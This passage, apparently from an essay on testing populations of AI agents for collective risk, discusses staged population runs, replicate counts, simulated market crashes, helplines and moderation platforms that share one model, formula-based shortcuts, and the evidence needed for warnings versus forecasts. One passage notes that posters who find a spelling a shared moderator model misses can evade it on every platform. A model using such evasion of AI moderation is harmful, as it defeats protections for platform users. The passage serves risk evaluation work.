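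In the third stage, testers put the agents together and increase the population until the outcome changes, then increase it further. Suppose a market can absorb 30 sellers an hour before the price falls enough to make others sell, and 10% of agents sell in a given hour. With 100 agents, there are 10 sellers and the market absorbs them. With 400, there are 40, and the price falls enough that others follow. Testers who stopped at 100 would find no effect and could wrongly conclude that none exists. Testers also have to decide whether each new agent brings new money into the market or replaces a human trader, since this affects how many sellers the market can absorb.

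Fourth, testers need at least eight replicate runs at each population size near the change. Every run needs a matched population whose agents can't see or affect each other, so that testers can distinguish the effect of interaction from agents independently reacting alike.

The fifth stage varies the shocks and the mixture of models. Each population in the song experiment used a single model, and the paper lists mixed populations as a next step. A market in which half the agents run on one model may be much safer than one in which all of them do, or it may be hardly safer if the different models learned similar habits.

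Finally, testers could compare a simulation with deployment records. They could simulate DX Terminal Pro 59 times and check whether the real number of selling waves falls within the simulated range. If the simulation were accurate, the real number would fall outside that range only about 3% of the time (2 in 60). A single real history can therefore be strong evidence against a simulation, but a result within the range is weaker evidence for it, because a poor simulation with a very wide range would also pass.

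### Markets, helplines and platforms

In a market, the agents affect each other through prices, so a population run could be one simulated trading week that includes a false headline. The outcomes to record are the largest fall in price and how long the price takes to recover. The main factor to vary is the share of money controlled by agents that use the same model. The simulation also needs traders who buy when prices are low, or every wave of selling will end in a crash.

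Callers to different helplines rarely affect each other, and the systemic risk comes mainly from sharing a model. Suppose every model has a 5% chance each month of an update that makes it miss indirect hints of suicide. If 20 helplines use 20 different models, there is a 64% chance that at least one gets a faulty update and practically no chance that all do. If they share one model, there is a 95% chance that none does and a 5% chance that all do. On average, one helpline a month gets a faulty update in both cases, but after a faulty update to a shared model, a caller who gets a poor response from one helpline can't get a better one from another. The unit of analysis for this claim is the update. Testing 100,000 simulated callers after one update measures that update precisely but provides only one observation of how updates turn out.

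Helplines can also affect each other if they share human staff. An agent that becomes slightly more cautious may hand over twice as many conversations to staff, and if every helpline's agent does so on the same evening, callers at high risk could wait longer for a person. A population run would simulate one evening across all the helplines, with a fixed number of staff, and measure how long the callers at highest risk wait.

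Platforms that share a moderator risk making the same mistakes and being evaded in the same way. If five platforms each have a 2% chance of wrongly removing a given acceptable post, and their errors are independent, the chance that all five remove it is about 3 in a billion. If they share one moderator that decides the same way every time, the chance is 2%. Once people who post abuse find a spelling that the shared moderator misses, they can use it on all the platforms. A population run would cover several simulated weeks, with users who reword their posts and move between platforms, because a single-day test would miss this adaptation. Its results can be compared with how removals and appeals changed on several real platforms after they switched to the same model.

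### Whether theory can replace most of the runs

*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) argues that a few equations can predict the collective behaviour of language-model agents, as they often do in economics and physics. It notes that a single run with a thousand agents can cost tens of dollars and take tens of hours. If each agent reacts only to one number describing the whole population, such as the inflation rate, a simple formula fitted to a few queries can replace the agent. The error in the collective result then shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*, where *N* is the number of agents, so a hundredfold increase in population cuts the error to a tenth.

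This is a strong argument against using 10.6 million calls for a blind search. A formula takes very little computation, so testers could simulate 10,000 populations in every condition and run the real agents only in the conditions where the crash rate changes sharply. The formula must include chance, though. In the two-song example, the average final share is 50% at any population size, but this doesn't describe most individual populations.

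The approach is less suitable when agents talk to particular neighbours or remember past dealings, because one number no longer captures what each agent is reacting to. A formula fitted to ordinary days may also be wrong about a crash, when agents read messages unlike any in the fitting data. A fairly small number of full runs can check for this. If the formula predicts a crash in 20% of markets and none occurs in 20 full runs, the formula is probably wrong, because a correct formula would give that result only about 1% of the time.

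### Warnings and forecasts

Safety researchers may reply that we should not wait for 59 population runs before addressing a serious danger. In *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025) deliberately describe threats that few people have yet observed. They argue that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system and that defences are best designed while the technology is still developing.

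A warning needs less proof than a forecast. A warning is a claim that something can happen, and one population run in which it does is enough to show this, at least in the simulation. A forecast is a claim about how often it will happen, which requires repeated runs and evidence that the simulation resembles the real system. *The Energy Society* (2026), a small study of agents competing or cooperating for energy, makes only the weaker claim, describing its results as "evidence of possible dynamics".

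A single crash in a simulation can be enough to justify a precaution. Suppose a false headline causes a crash in one of eight simulated markets. The 95% interval for the crash rate is 0.3% to 53%, which is too wide to be a useful forecast. But if a brief trading halt costs $1 million and a crash costs $500 million, the halt only has to prevent a crash after more than 0.2% of such headlines to be worth using. Even the bottom of the interval is above 0.2%, so the halt is justified if it works and the simulation is realistic enough.

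Even under the lower standard, testers who issue a warning should report how many simulated worlds they ran, including the uneventful ones, because almost any outcome will turn up somewhere if they try enough. They should also show that the outcome is absent or milder when the agents can't interact, and that the conditions that produced it could plausibly arise outside the simulation. Precautions have drawbacks too. If a regulator required every helpline to use a different model, some would have to use a worse one.

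With those details, the testers in this example could write: "In one of eight simulated markets, 400 copies of this agent crashed the market in response to a false headline. No crash occurred in eight matched markets where the agents could not see each other's effect on prices." They could not write that such agents will crash one market in eight, or that interaction raises the crash rate, because the difference between one crash in eight runs and none in eight could easily be due to chance.
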